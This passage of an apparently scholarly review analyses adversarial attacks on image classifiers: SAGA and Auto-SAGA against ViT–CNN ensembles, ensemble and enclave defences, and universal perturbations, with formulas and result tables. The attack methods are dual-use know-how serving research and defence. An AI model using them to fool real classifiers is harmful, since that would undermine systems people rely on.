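Each layer contains several attention heads, the parallel averages described earlier. Each head has a square table of weights W, and row i of the table gives the share that token i takes from every other token. Rollout first averages the tables of all n_h heads in a layer. A token also keeps its old content through the skip connection, which rollout represents by mixing the averaged table half and half with the identity matrix I:

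$$A_l = 0.5\left(\frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{i=1}^{n_h} W_{l,i}\right) + 0.5\,I.$$

Each row of A_l sums to 1 and can be read as the proportions of a token that come from each token in the layer below. Multiplying the matrices from the last layer down to the first gives the proportions of each final token that come from each part of the original input.

An invented example with two layers, a class token and two patches shows why the multiplication is necessary. Suppose that, after the mixing, the class token in the second layer is 0.6 itself, 0.3 patch 1 and 0.1 patch 2. In the first layer, the recipes are:

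| Token after layer 1 | Class token | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Patch 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Patch 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Patch 1's total contribution to the final class token is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.35. For patch 2 it is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8, which is also 0.35. The totals are equal even though the last layer takes three times as much from patch 1's token as from patch 2's, because by then patch 1's token already contains a good deal of patch 2.

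Rollout is a rough estimate. It leaves out the contents of the value vectors and the effect of the small network after each attention step, and the half-and-half mix is a convention.

#### From patches to pixels

For the 224-pixel ViT described earlier, the product of the matrices has 197 rows and 197 columns, one for each token, but SAGA requires a number for every pixel value. The natural way to get these numbers is to take the class token's row, since the label depends on that token alone, and drop the class token's own entry. The remaining 196 numbers form a 14 by 14 grid in the order of the patches. Enlarging the grid to 224 by 224 spreads each patch's number over its 256 pixels, and the three colour channels share the result. SAGA then multiplies this map by the image, entry by entry.

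The printed formula compresses all of this into one line, which is equivalent to

$$\phi_v = \left(B_1 B_2 \cdots B_N\right) \odot x,\qquad B_l = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{h}\left(W_{l,h} + I\right),$$

where N is the number of layers and h runs over the heads in layer l.

Taken literally, the formula multiplies a table of tokens by a grid of pixels of a different size, so some conversion is needed. Mahmood and colleagues released code for the CIFAR-10 attack, and anyone repeating the experiment should take such details from it.

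The formula also sums over the heads, whereas the text describes an average, which is probably what was intended. Compared with averaging, summing would multiply each layer's matrix by the number of heads. Over the 24 layers of ViT-L-16, even two heads per layer would enlarge the map by a factor of 2^24, or nearly 17 million. The map would still pick out the same patches, since every pixel would be scaled equally, but the ViT's term in the blend would become vastly larger. That would be hard to reconcile with the CIFAR-10 results, where the CNN's gradient easily dominates when the two weights are equal.

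### What the attention map can and cannot change

The map φ can't be negative if pixel values lie between 0 and 1, as they do in this study. Attention weights are positive because they come from an exponential, and the identity matrix contains only zeros and ones. Adding and multiplying these numbers, then multiplying by the pixels, never produces a negative result.

This limits what φ can do. Against a lone ViT, multiplying the gradient by a positive number leaves its sign as it was, so the attack takes the same steps with the map as without it. The only exception is a pixel value of exactly 0. There φ is 0 as well, and the attack leaves the value alone. (Some ViTs expect images rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If somebody put those values into the formula, φ would be negative in dark areas and the attack would lower the ViT's loss there.)

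With two models, φ makes no difference where their gradients have the same sign, because the blend has that sign too. Where they disagree, the ViT's sign wins if

$$\alpha_v\, \phi\, |g_v| > \alpha_k\, |g_k|,$$

where g_v and g_k are the two gradients at that pixel value. So the map helps to decide, pixel by pixel, which model the attack follows.

This example uses invented gradients and attention values. The weights are 0.0002 for the CNN and 0.998 for the ViT, close to those Mahmood and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. For one pixel value, the CNN's gradient is +6 and the ViT's is −0.002.

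| φ | CNN's term | ViT's term | Sum | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.0012 | −0.0018 | −0.0006 | Down, as the ViT's gradient points |
| 0.1 | +0.0012 | −0.0002 | +0.0010 | Up, as the CNN's gradient points |

The changeover comes at a φ of about 0.6. With equal weights, the CNN's term would be thousands of times larger in both rows, and φ would be irrelevant. The example assumes the attacker has scaled the map so that its largest values are near 1. Without scaling, the class token's row sums to 1 over 197 tokens, so the average entry is about 0.005, and α would have to compensate.

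Where the two models' gradients have opposite signs, the ViT's gradient more often sets the direction of the change in patches that contribute a lot to the ViT's output, and the CNN's gradient more often sets it elsewhere. The map may count some information twice, because the ViT's gradient already reflects how strongly each pixel affects the ViT's loss, including through attention. Multiplying by the image also makes the split depend on brightness. At a black pixel, the CNN's gradient always sets the direction when the two disagree, and in a pure red area the ViT's gradient affects only the red channel. It's hard to see why this dependence on brightness would help the attack.

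### How often SAGA fooled the pair

Mahmood and colleagues tested SAGA on 1,000 correctly classified images from each data set, at the same budgets as in their transfer study. The ensemble paired ViT-L-16 with BiT-101x3 on the CIFAR data sets and with BiT-152x4 on ImageNet. They reported success rates of 74.0% on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet.

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material* gives the weights and each model's robust accuracy, in per cent:

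| Images and pair | ViT weight | CNN weight | ViT | CNN | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT and BiT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 94.9 | 0.1 | 47.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT and BiT | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 27.3 | 24.7 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT and ResNet-164 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.3 | 38.3 | 22.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT and ResNet-164 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 15.1 | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT and BiT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 48.9 | 26.3 |
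| CIFAR-100, ViT and BiT | 0.9985 | 0.0015 | 16.7 | 14.5 | 15.6 |
| ImageNet, ViT and BiT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 56.7 | 0.2 | 28.5 |
| ImageNet, ViT and BiT | 0.99 | 0.01 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 12.7 |

On both CIFAR sets, the reported success rate is 100% minus the mean robust accuracy of the two models, which is what an attacker can expect if the defense picks one of them at random. On ImageNet, the same calculation gives 87.3%, but the reported rate is 91.8%, and neither the paper nor its supplemental material explains the difference. The text of the supplemental material gives the ViT's weight on CIFAR-10 as 0.998, but the table gives 0.9998. The table is probably right, since its two weights add up to 1.

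A mean of this kind doesn't say how many images fooled both models, but it does set a minimum. Let a and b be the shares of images that fool each model, so that s = (a + b)/2. Every image that fools neither model or only one leaves less room for the rest, and the share that fools both must be at least

$$a + b - 1 = 2s - 1.$$

For CIFAR-10, this is 2 × 0.74 − 1, or 48%. For CIFAR-100 it is 68.8%, and for ImageNet it is 83.6% or about 75%, depending on which success rate is correct. The share also can't exceed the smaller of a and b, so on CIFAR-10 it lies between 48.0% and 72.7%.

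#### The effect of the weights

With equal weights on CIFAR-10, the attack fooled the BiT on 99.9% of the images and the ViT on 5.1%, about what one would expect from an attack on the BiT alone. The tuned weights favour the ViT by 5,000 to 1 and bring the two models to similar accuracies. For the same ViT paired with ResNet-164, the tuned weights favour the CNN by 99 to 1. A weight is therefore probably mostly a correction for gradient size, and shouldn't be read as a measure of how important a model is or how hard it is to fool. This would also explain why a weight as small as 0.0002 can't simply be 0, a question the supplemental material raises, because a large enough gradient can make the weighted term significant.

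The CIFAR-100 rows look wrong. At equal weights, accuracy under attack is 3.7% for the ViT and 48.9% for the BiT. Giving the ViT a much larger weight should lower its accuracy further and raise the BiT's, but the tuned row shows the opposite. Most likely, somebody swapped the two accuracies in the equal-weight row, which would not change their mean of 26.3%.

Mahmood and colleagues don't describe how they searched for the weights. If they tuned them on the same 1,000 images, the reported success rates somewhat overstate how well the attack would work on new images. But a white-box attacker has both models and can tune the attack on the images they want to change, so the rates are a fair measure of what such an attacker can do.

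#### The two baselines

Mahmood and colleagues compare SAGA with two simpler attacks on the same ensembles. "Single MIM" is the momentum attack on whichever single model gave the best transfer. "Basic" adds the two models' gradients without weighting them or using the attention map. SAGA beats both on all three data sets, but they show the baseline results only in a bar chart, without printed values.

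The numbers behind the 63.15% figure show roughly how much SAGA gained over the single-model attack. On CIFAR-10, the momentum attack on ViT-L-16 fooled that model 94.1% of the time, and the same images fooled BiT-101x3 44.7% of the time.

| Images | Fools the ViT | Transfers to the BiT | Mean | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.1 | 44.7 | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.3 | 50.0 | 72.7 | 84.4 |
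| ImageNet | 100.0 | 26.3 | 63.2 | 91.8 (or 87.3) |

These means are estimates, because the white-box and transfer attacks used different numbers of steps and different sets of images. Still, SAGA's advantage on CIFAR-10 appears to be less than five points, much smaller than on ImageNet. With equal weights, SAGA reached only 52.5% on CIFAR-10, considerably worse than attacking the ViT alone.

The mean slightly understates SAGA's strength, however. On CIFAR-10, the single-model attack fools the BiT on 44.7% of images, so it can fool both models on at most 44.7%. SAGA fools both on at least 48.0%. This difference would matter to a defender who used several models together instead of picking one at random.

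### Did the attention map help?

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the attention map. SAGA differs from Basic in both the weights and the map, so the gap between them can't be credited to either one. Replacing φ with ones, retuning the weights and checking whether the success rate falls would show whether the map helps. Retuning is essential because φ also changes the overall size of the ViT's term, so weights tuned with the map would be wrong without it.

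The equal-weight runs come a bit closer to isolating the map's effect. If they included φ, as their place among the SAGA results suggests, they differ from Basic only in the map. But on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the BiT's gradient dominates at equal weights, so the map rarely affects the outcome where the two models' gradients disagree. A small difference from Basic therefore wouldn't tell us much about what the map does with well-chosen weights.

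The evidence for the weights is far better. Tuning them cut mean robust accuracy from 47.5% to 26.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.5% to 12.7% on ImageNet, with the rest of the attack unchanged. It's quite possible that a properly weighted sum of two gradients would have done about as well without the self-attention that gives the attack its name.

### SAGA is not a transfer attack

SAGA is a white-box attack on both models. It needs gradients from each at every step, and its images are tested only on the models used to make them. Its 91.8% success rate therefore isn't comparable to a CNN-to-ViT transfer rate of 16.8%. Mahmood and colleagues say that the attack would not work without the models' parameters, and their ensemble did much better against black-box attackers.

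SAGA does add evidence about transfer, by showing that most of the ImageNet photographs have at least one altered version, within 16/255, that both ViT-L-16 and BiT-152x4 get wrong. An attack on the BiT alone finds such a version at most 13.5% of the time.

SAGA's success against both models is equally compatible with a flaw they share and with two separate attacks laid over each other, each at reduced strength. Even two classifiers with entirely unrelated gradients would be open to a joint attack, as the estimate with p = 0.75 suggests, because the attacker can use some of an image's many pixel values against one model and some against the other.

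### Auto-SAGA: weights that adjust themselves

*Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) points out two drawbacks of SAGA. The attacker has to find a good weight for every model in the ensemble, and then use the same weights for every image and every step. The paper's own attack, Auto-SAGA, starts from a set of weights and corrects them as it runs.

After each step, Auto-SAGA projects the image back into the ε-ball and then measures how far the attack still has to go, using

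$$F = \max\left(s_t - \max_{j \ne t} s_j,\; -\kappa\right).$$

Here s_j is the probability that a model gives to label j, and t is the correct label. While the model is right, F is the correct label's lead over its nearest rival. With κ = 0, the value that Xu and colleagues use, F falls to 0 once another label draws level, and pushing further earns nothing. The attack changes each weight in the direction that lowers F:

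$$\alpha_m \leftarrow \alpha_m - r\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \alpha_m},$$

where r sets the size of the correction.

The difficulty is in computing that derivative. The weights affect the image only through the sign function, which is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero, so its derivative is zero and gives no guidance. Xu and colleagues replace the sign, for this calculation only, with a smooth curve that rises steeply from −1 to 1. This leads to

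$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial \alpha_m} \approx u\,\epsilon_s\,\mathrm{sech}^2\left(u \sum_{m} g_m\right) \odot g_m,$$

where g_m is model m's gradient and u controls how steep the curve is. The function sech² is 1 at zero and falls off quickly on either side. So the correction depends mostly on pixel values where the models' gradients nearly cancel, which are the ones where a slight change of weight could reverse the step. (Differentiating the full update would leave α and φ inside this expression as well. The printed version omits both, which makes it a cruder approximation.)

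#### What it gained

Xu and colleagues developed Auto-SAGA for spiking neural networks, whose units pass on brief binary pulses instead of continuous values. A pulse has no useful gradient, so the attacker has to use an approximate one. Every pair of models in their main results includes at least one spiking network, and none combines an ordinary CNN with a ViT.

Unlike the first SAGA study, they also count an attack as successful only if both models misclassify the image. The equal-weight SAGA run on CIFAR-10 fooled both models on only about 5% of images, although it fooled at least one on at least 99.9% and a randomly chosen one on 52.5%.

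The table gives some of their results under the stricter rule, as percentages. A "converted" spiking network starts from the weights of an ordinary CNN, while the others were trained from scratch.

| Pair | Images | Best single-model attack | SAGA, equal weights | Auto-SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 and spiking ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 12.5 | 23.9 | 93.8 |
| ViT-L-16 and spiking VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 10.7 | 52.4 | 73.2 |
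| ViT-L-16 and converted ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 16.0 | 36.6 | 99.0 |
| ViT-L-16 and converted VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 9.5 | 28.4 | 92.7 |
| ViT-L-16 and converted VGG-16 | ImageNet | 65.3 | 78.4 | 98.8 |

The converted networks are the closest thing here to a CNN. On CIFAR-10, images made on an ordinary ResNet fooled the converted one 99.1% of the time, so the two seem to have nearly the same weaknesses. Auto-SAGA's 99.0% against ViT-L-16 and the converted ResNet is therefore a reasonable hint of how it would do against a ViT and a small ResNet. Tuned SAGA fooled both ViT-L-16 and ResNet-164 on somewhere between 70.1% and 84.9% of images, but comparing the two results isn't a clean measure of progress because the networks paired with ViT-L-16 differ.

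Over 13 pairs of models on CIFAR-10, Auto-SAGA beat SAGA by 41.4 percentage points on average. But Xu and colleagues ran SAGA with both weights at 0.5, the setting that had already done badly in 2021. The comparison therefore shows the gain over untuned weights, not whether adjusting the weights at every step beats fixing them at well-chosen values.

Auto-SAGA was much less successful against spiking networks trained on adversarial examples. In five of six such pairings on CIFAR-10, it fooled both models less than 25% of the time, so the near-perfect rates hold only for models without this training.

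A later version of *Attacking the Spike* replaces Auto-SAGA with MDSE, which also adjusts how it approximates the spiking network's gradient. Xu and colleagues compare MDSE with an older attack that combines several models' gradients using hand-set weights, momentum and random changes to the input. On CIFAR-10, with an ordinary VGG-16 and a spiking ResNet, the older attack fooled both models on 86.6% of images, compared with 90.4% for MDSE and 26.6% for equal-weight SAGA. The test did not include a ViT, but for that pair, at least, an attacker could get most of the improvement over equal-weight SAGA without automatic weights.

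## Mixed ensembles as a defence, from 2021 on

SAGA needs the parameters of both models. An attacker without them has to query the ensemble or use adversarial images made on another model, and the low transfer rates found in 2021 suggested that such images would rarely fool both members. Mahmood and colleagues therefore retested the same pairs, ViT-L-16 with a BiT, under black-box attacks.

### Three ways to combine the answers

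A majority vote returns the label that most of the models predict. It usually doesn't reduce clean accuracy, since the other models can outvote one model's mistake. But it needs at least three models, and the attacker doesn't have to fool all of them. With two ViTs and a CNN, adversarial images made on one ViT will often fool the other, and the two ViTs then outvote the CNN.

Absolute consensus returns a label only if all the models agree, and otherwise flags the image as adversarial. An attack succeeds only if all the models give the same wrong label. On ImageNet, the momentum attack that had an expected success rate of 63.15% under random selection could fool a consensus of the same two models on at most 26.3% of images. But the ensemble also rejects clean images on which its members disagree. The two ImageNet models classify 85.4% and 85.3% of clean images correctly, so the share that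 both get right is somewhere between 70.7% and 85.3%.

With random selection, clean accuracy is the average of the members' accuracies. Mahmood and colleagues chose random selection to avoid the loss of clean accuracy that comes with requiring consensus, and reported clean accuracies of 98.2% on CIFAR-10, 92.83% on CIFAR-100 and 85.37% on ImageNet.

### RayS and the randomly chosen model

RayS, a label-only attack that Chen and Gu published in 2020, looks for a direction in which a small change to the image crosses the decision boundary. Each direction is a pattern of plus and minus signs, one per pixel value, so moving a distance r along it changes every value by r. The attack succeeds once it finds a direction that crosses the boundary at a distance r no larger than ε.

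The search starts from one pattern of signs and flips them in whole blocks, which get smaller as the search goes on. For each new pattern, the attacker first checks whether the target misclassifies the image at the shortest distance found so far. If not, they drop the pattern. If so, the boundary is closer in this direction, and a binary search locates it.

This works because a single model always classifies the same image the same way. Suppose that, in some direction, the ViT's boundary is at 0.06 and the BiT's at 0.02. At a distance of 0.04, an ensemble that picks one of the two at random for each query classifies the image correctly half the time. The attacker may drop a good pattern because the query happened to reach the ViT, and the binary search may stop anywhere between the two boundaries.

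With 10,000 queries per image, Mahmood and colleagues found that the ensemble raised robust accuracy by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. They don't name the single model from which they measured these gains. They compared the ensemble with ViT-L-16 and a small ResNet, and *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material* gives the accuracy of each under RayS, apart from CIFAR-100. The ensemble's own accuracy would then be:

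| Images | ViT-L-16 alone | ResNet alone | Ensemble, if the gain is over the ViT | Ensemble, if the gain is over the ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.5 | 0.8 | 81.0 | 67.3 |
| ImageNet | 25.9 | 3.1 | 58.0 | 35.2 |

An image that fools only one of the two models succeeds half the time. Since the ensemble kept at least 66.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, at least 33% of the searches must have ended with an image that fooled neither model. Yet RayS fooled ViT-L-16 alone on 85.5% of images and BiT-101x3 alone on 96.3%. The random choice of model therefore seems to have disrupted the search itself, which is a separate effect from the two models sharing few weaknesses.

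An attacker who knew about the random selection could repeat each query and accept a pattern only if, say, five answers in a row were wrong. An image that fools only one model would pass this test about 3% of the time. The attacker could stop at the first correct answer, so the test would take one query if the image fools neither model and about two on average if it fools one. The search would still be harder, since it would need a direction that fools both models, but SAGA finds such images within the budget for many photographs. Neither the main paper nor its supplemental material describes such a change to RayS, so the gains are best read as results against an attacker who didn't allow for the randomness.

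### The adaptive attack

The second attack trains a surrogate, which Mahmood and colleagues call the synthetic model, on labels produced by the defence. They gave the attacker all the CIFAR-10 training images and ran the momentum attack on a ViT-B-32 surrogate pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, because CNN surrogates had done worse against the ensemble. The ensemble kept 57% robust accuracy, 26.2 points more than a single model. They ran this test only on CIFAR-10 because it required so much computation.

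Random selection does little to hinder this attack. Both members classify nearly all clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so they assign almost the same labels, and the synthetic model can learn from either. The protection has to come from adversarial examples transferring poorly from the synthetic model to at least one member.

The same paper's transfer matrix makes the 57% robust accuracy look too favourable. In that matrix, adversarial images made with the momentum attack on an independently trained ViT-B-32, with the same pre-training and the same ε, fooled ViT-L-16 75.5% of the time and BiT-101x3 62.0% of the time. Under random selection between the two models, they would succeed 68.8% of the time on average, leaving about 31% robust accuracy, and the attacker would not need to query the ensemble. The two tests used different sets of images, but that probably doesn't explain the 26-point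 difference. The synthetic model may have been a worse surrogate than the independently trained one.

In this example the ensemble does worse than the BiT alone, whose robust accuracy would be 38.0%. For any fixed set of images, random selection gives the average of its members' robust accuracies, so it can't beat the better member. It helps only because the attacker must choose an image before knowing which model will classify it, and the image that works best against one member may work poorly against the other.

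### Choosing the odds by game theory

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, treat this choice as a game. The attacker knows every model's parameters but not which model will receive the image. Let R_{d,a} be the robust accuracy of defence d under attack a. The defender picks a probability λ_d for each defence so as to maximise the accuracy r that is guaranteed against every attack on the list:

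$$\max_{\lambda,\,r}\; r\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_d \lambda_d R_{d,a} \ge r\;\text{ for every attack } a,\qquad \sum_d \lambda_d = 1.$$

A computer can solve this quickly as a linear program. The framework is called GaME. Rathbun and colleagues also built a stronger attack, MAGE, which adds momentum to Auto-SAGA and averages gradients over any random transformations a defence applies.

Two of their CIFAR-10 defences, a ResNet-164 and a ViT-L-16, both trained on adversarial examples, form a small version of the game. The first two columns below show their measurements of robust accuracy, and the last two show averages computed from those measurements.

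| Attack | ResNet | ViT | 64% ResNet, 36% ViT | 86% ResNet, 14% ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on the ResNet | 45.0 | 84.0 | 59.0 | 50.5 |
| APGD on the ViT | 76.0 | 28.5 | 58.9 | 69.4 |
| MAGE on both | 52.0 | 40.5 | 47.9 | 50.4 |

If the attacker could only attack one model at a time, the defender would choose the ResNet 64% of the time and keep about 59% accuracy, compared with 45% for the ResNet alone. MAGE, which attacks both models jointly, cuts this to 47.9%. The defender's best response is to use the ResNet more often, which guarantees about 50%. Mixing a CNN and a ViT therefore still helps here against a white-box attacker, but a joint attack removes most of the benefit.

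The full CIFAR-10 game had seven defences, including spiking networks and BaRT, which puts each image through a random series of transformations before a BiT classifies it. A smaller game on Tiny ImageNet had four. Rathbun and colleagues also let several models vote on the same image, by majority or by averaging their probabilities. In one version, the ensemble flags an image as adversarial if no label gets more votes than all the others, and a flagged attack counts as failed.

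| Images | Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One model at a time | 86.0 | 56.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Up to four, averaged | 93.7 | 62.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Up to three, with flagging | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | One model at a time | 72.0 | 22.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Up to four, averaged | 75.8 | 23.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Up to two, with flagging | 63.7 | 57.4 |

The best single defence had a robust accuracy of 45% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Tiny ImageNet. The paper's headline figures are slightly higher than those in this table because they combine the best robust accuracy of one configuration with the clean accuracy of another. For CIFAR-10 without flagging, for example, the paper pairs 63% robust accuracy with 96.2% clean accuracy, but the ensemble with that clean accuracy had 61.2% robust accuracy.

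Combining CNNs with transformers contributed very little of the gain on CIFAR-10. When the ensemble uses one model at a time, the solution assigns the adversarially trained ViT a probability of just 3.5% and most of the rest to the ResNet, a spiking network and BaRT. The combination matters more on Tiny ImageNet, where the ViT gets 30.4%.

The guarantee also covers only the listed attacks. Rathbun and colleagues tested the ensembles on new images, but with the same attacks they had used to set the probabilities. None of those attacks targets more than two defences at once, because MAGE works less well against three. A better attack on all seven could lower the ensembles' scores considerably.

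#### Breaking a consensus

Flagging raises robust accuracy so much because ordinary attacks aren't designed to make the models agree on a wrong label. MAGE-D is designed to do this. It first runs MAGE to find the wrong labels that individual models return, then runs a targeted attack that pushes all the models towards one of those labels.

Rathbun and colleagues tested a plain ViT-L-16 and BiT-50x1 under absolute consensus, the strictest way to combine a CNN and a transformer. The pair flags any input on which the two models disagree. On Tiny ImageNet it had 69.7% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 85.3% under MAGE but 0% under MAGE-D, a white-box attack that aims to make the models agree.

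### Hiding the gradient in hardware

Keeping a model secret is especially hard in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data and each receives a full copy. A dishonest participant can compute a white-box attack on their copy and use the resulting images against the other participants' copies. In *Pelta*, Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni (2023) propose hiding a small part of the model from the device's user in an enclave, a protected area of the processor.

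By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is a product,

$$\nabla_x L = J^{\top}\delta,$$

where J describes how the first layers' output changes with each pixel value, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Pelta puts J in the enclave, along with the weights and outputs from which an attacker could work it out. For a ViT, this covers everything up to the addition of the position vectors, and for a BiT, the first convolution and the step after it. The attacker still has δ, but it has the wrong shape for an image and doesn't show how to change the pixels.

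The enclaves Queyrut and colleagues considered hold at most about 30 MB, while large transformers often exceed 500 MB, so they can't hide the whole model. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (2023), which tests Pelta more fully, estimates that the hidden parts of ViT-L-16 and BiT-152x4 together need less than 16 MB.

It then runs SAGA against the pair with neither, one, or both models shielded. Where J is missing, the attacker uses a randomly initialised filter to enlarge δ to the size of the image. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

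| Images | Model | No shield | ViT shielded | BiT shielded | Both shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L-16 | 28.1 | 99.2 | 14.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | BiT-101x3 | 25.2 | 0.3 | 78.9 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random selection | 27.2 | 49.7 | 46.4 | 98.8 |
| ImageNet | ViT-L-16 | 6.3 | 99.2 | 6.1 | 97.5 |
| ImageNet | BiT-152x4 | 15.2 | 0.6 | 45.5 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet | Random selection | 10.8 | 49.9 | 25.8 | 87.0 |

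When only the ViT is shielded, SAGA becomes an attack on the BiT, and its images hardly ever transfer to the ViT. Shielding only the BiT works less well, partly because images made on ViTs transfer better. An attacker can also recover some useful information by enlarging δ, because the output of the BiT's hidden layer keeps the layout of the picture. Even with both models shielded, the attack fools the ImageNet BiT on 23.8% of images, while random noise of the same size fools it on none.

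The random filter is a weak attempt to get around the shield. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that defences which only hide or distort gradients tend to fail once the attacker trains a substitute for the missing part. Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a participant has limited time before the shared model changes. Neither Pelta study tests a trained substitute. They also leave open the case in which the defender starts from a published model, whose first layers the attacker could download and use in place of the hidden ones.

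The shield does not protect against RayS, an attack that needs only the model's predicted labels, and a participant can query their own copy without limit. Neither study includes a query-based attack.

### Secrecy and low transfer

Researchers have continued to combine the two architectures. *RobustBlack* (2024), a benchmark of black-box attacks on defended models, includes an ensemble of a large CNN (ConvNeXt V2-L) and a Swin transformer. Earlier work had found that this combination improved both clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet.

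For the plain ensembles of 2021, protection depends on keeping the parameters secret, since an attacker who obtains them can run SAGA. It also depends on low transfer between the two families, which the defender can't control. Suppose adversarial images made on a surrogate resembling one member of the ensemble fool that member 90% of the time and the other member 20% of the time. Random selection then gives 45% robust accuracy, 35 points more than the first member alone. If a better attack raises the 20% to 80%, the ensemble's robust accuracy falls to 15%, and its advantage shrinks to five points.

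## Universal perturbations and IAM-UAP

The attacks described so far compute a new change for every image. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single pattern that the attacker computes once and can add to any image, with no further gradients or queries. This suits transfer attacks because the attacker can compute the pattern on a surrogate before seeing the images that the victim will classify.

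In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues define a universal perturbation v by two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \epsilon,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\left[\,C(x+v)\ne C(x)\,\right]\ge 1-\delta.$$

C(x) is the classifier's label for image x, μ is the distribution of natural images, and δ is the share of images on which the attacker will accept failure. The first condition limits the size of v. Most of the studies below use the maximum norm with ε = 10/255. The probability in the second condition is the fooling rate.

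The fooling rate compares the classifier's label for an image before and after the perturbation, without using the correct label. If the classifier had already mislabelled the image, a switch to any other label counts as a success, even a switch to the correct one. An attacker can therefore measure the fooling rate on unlabelled photographs.

A single perturbation that fools a classifier on most images has to change pixels more than perturbations made separately for each image. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that studies of universal perturbations on ImageNet had changed each pixel value by up to 10 levels, while a separate change of only 2 levels for each image is often enough to considerably reduce a normally trained classifier's accuracy.

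### Building the pattern image by image

The algorithm that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images one at a time. If adding v already changes the label of image x_i, the algorithm moves on. If not, it looks for the smallest extra change that takes the image across the decision boundary,

$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x_i+v+r)\ne C(x_i),$$

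and adds it to the pattern:

$$v \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon(v+\Delta v_i).$$

The projection Π clips every entry of v to the range from −ε to ε. The algorithm finds each Δv_i with DeepFool, an attack that treats the classifier as linear near the current image and steps towards the closest decision boundary. Later updates to v can stop it from fooling earlier images, so the algorithm passes through the images repeatedly until the fooling rate on the set exceeds 1 − δ.

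With 10,000 training images, ten for each ImageNet category, the method produced patterns that changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new images, depending on which of six CNNs was attacked. Even a pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than one per category, fooled the CNN GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the new images.

Shuffling the training images produces a different pattern. Five patterns made this way for GoogLeNet looked alike but were almost perpendicular to one another, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1. A network therefore has many universal perturbations, and an attacker can't tell from the fooling rate on the surrogate which of them will transfer best.

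Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute such patterns to the geometry of the decision boundary. The smallest change that alters an image's label is perpendicular to the boundary at the point where it crosses. They collected these directions for many images on CaffeNet, an older CNN, and found that a small number of directions accounted for most of their variation. A random vector built from the 100 most important directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images. An ordinary random vector of the same Euclidean length fooled it on 10%, and the computed universal perturbation fooled it on 85%.

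If the boundaries near different images were unrelated, a universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise with the same effect. They estimate that such noise is at least ten times as large as the perturbation they found.

Further training on perturbed images gave little protection. Ten universal perturbations were prepared for VGG-F, another CNN, which was then trained for five more passes with these added to half of the images. A new universal perturbation still fooled the network 76.2% of the time, compared with 93.7% before the extra training. When the whole procedure was repeated on the retrained network, the rate rose slightly, to 80.0%.

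### The mini-batch version

The image-by-image algorithm is slow because it runs DeepFool on every image that it hasn't yet fooled, and nothing guarantees that its passes will reach the target rate. Shafahi and colleagues replaced it with ordinary gradient ascent on an average loss:

$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\{L(f(x_i+v),y_i),\,\beta\}.$$

Each step takes a mini-batch B, a small group of training images, and moves the pattern in the direction that raises their average loss. With sign steps of size α, the update is

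$$v\leftarrow\Pi_\epsilon\left(v+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla_v\min\{L(f(x_i+v),y_i),\,\beta\}\right)\right).$$

This is almost the same as PGD, except that the gradient is an average over many images and v carries over from one batch to the next.

The cap β keeps a single image from dominating the average, which can happen because the usual loss has no upper limit. Suppose one pattern gives a loss of 100 on one image and 0.1 on nine others, while a second gives a loss of 3 on all ten, enough to fool the classifier each time. Without a cap, the averages are 10.09 and 3, so the attack would select the pattern that fools only one image. With β = 5, the averages are 0.59 and 3, so it would select the second. An image whose loss has passed the cap also stops contributing to the gradient, so the remaining steps focus on images that the classifier still gets right.

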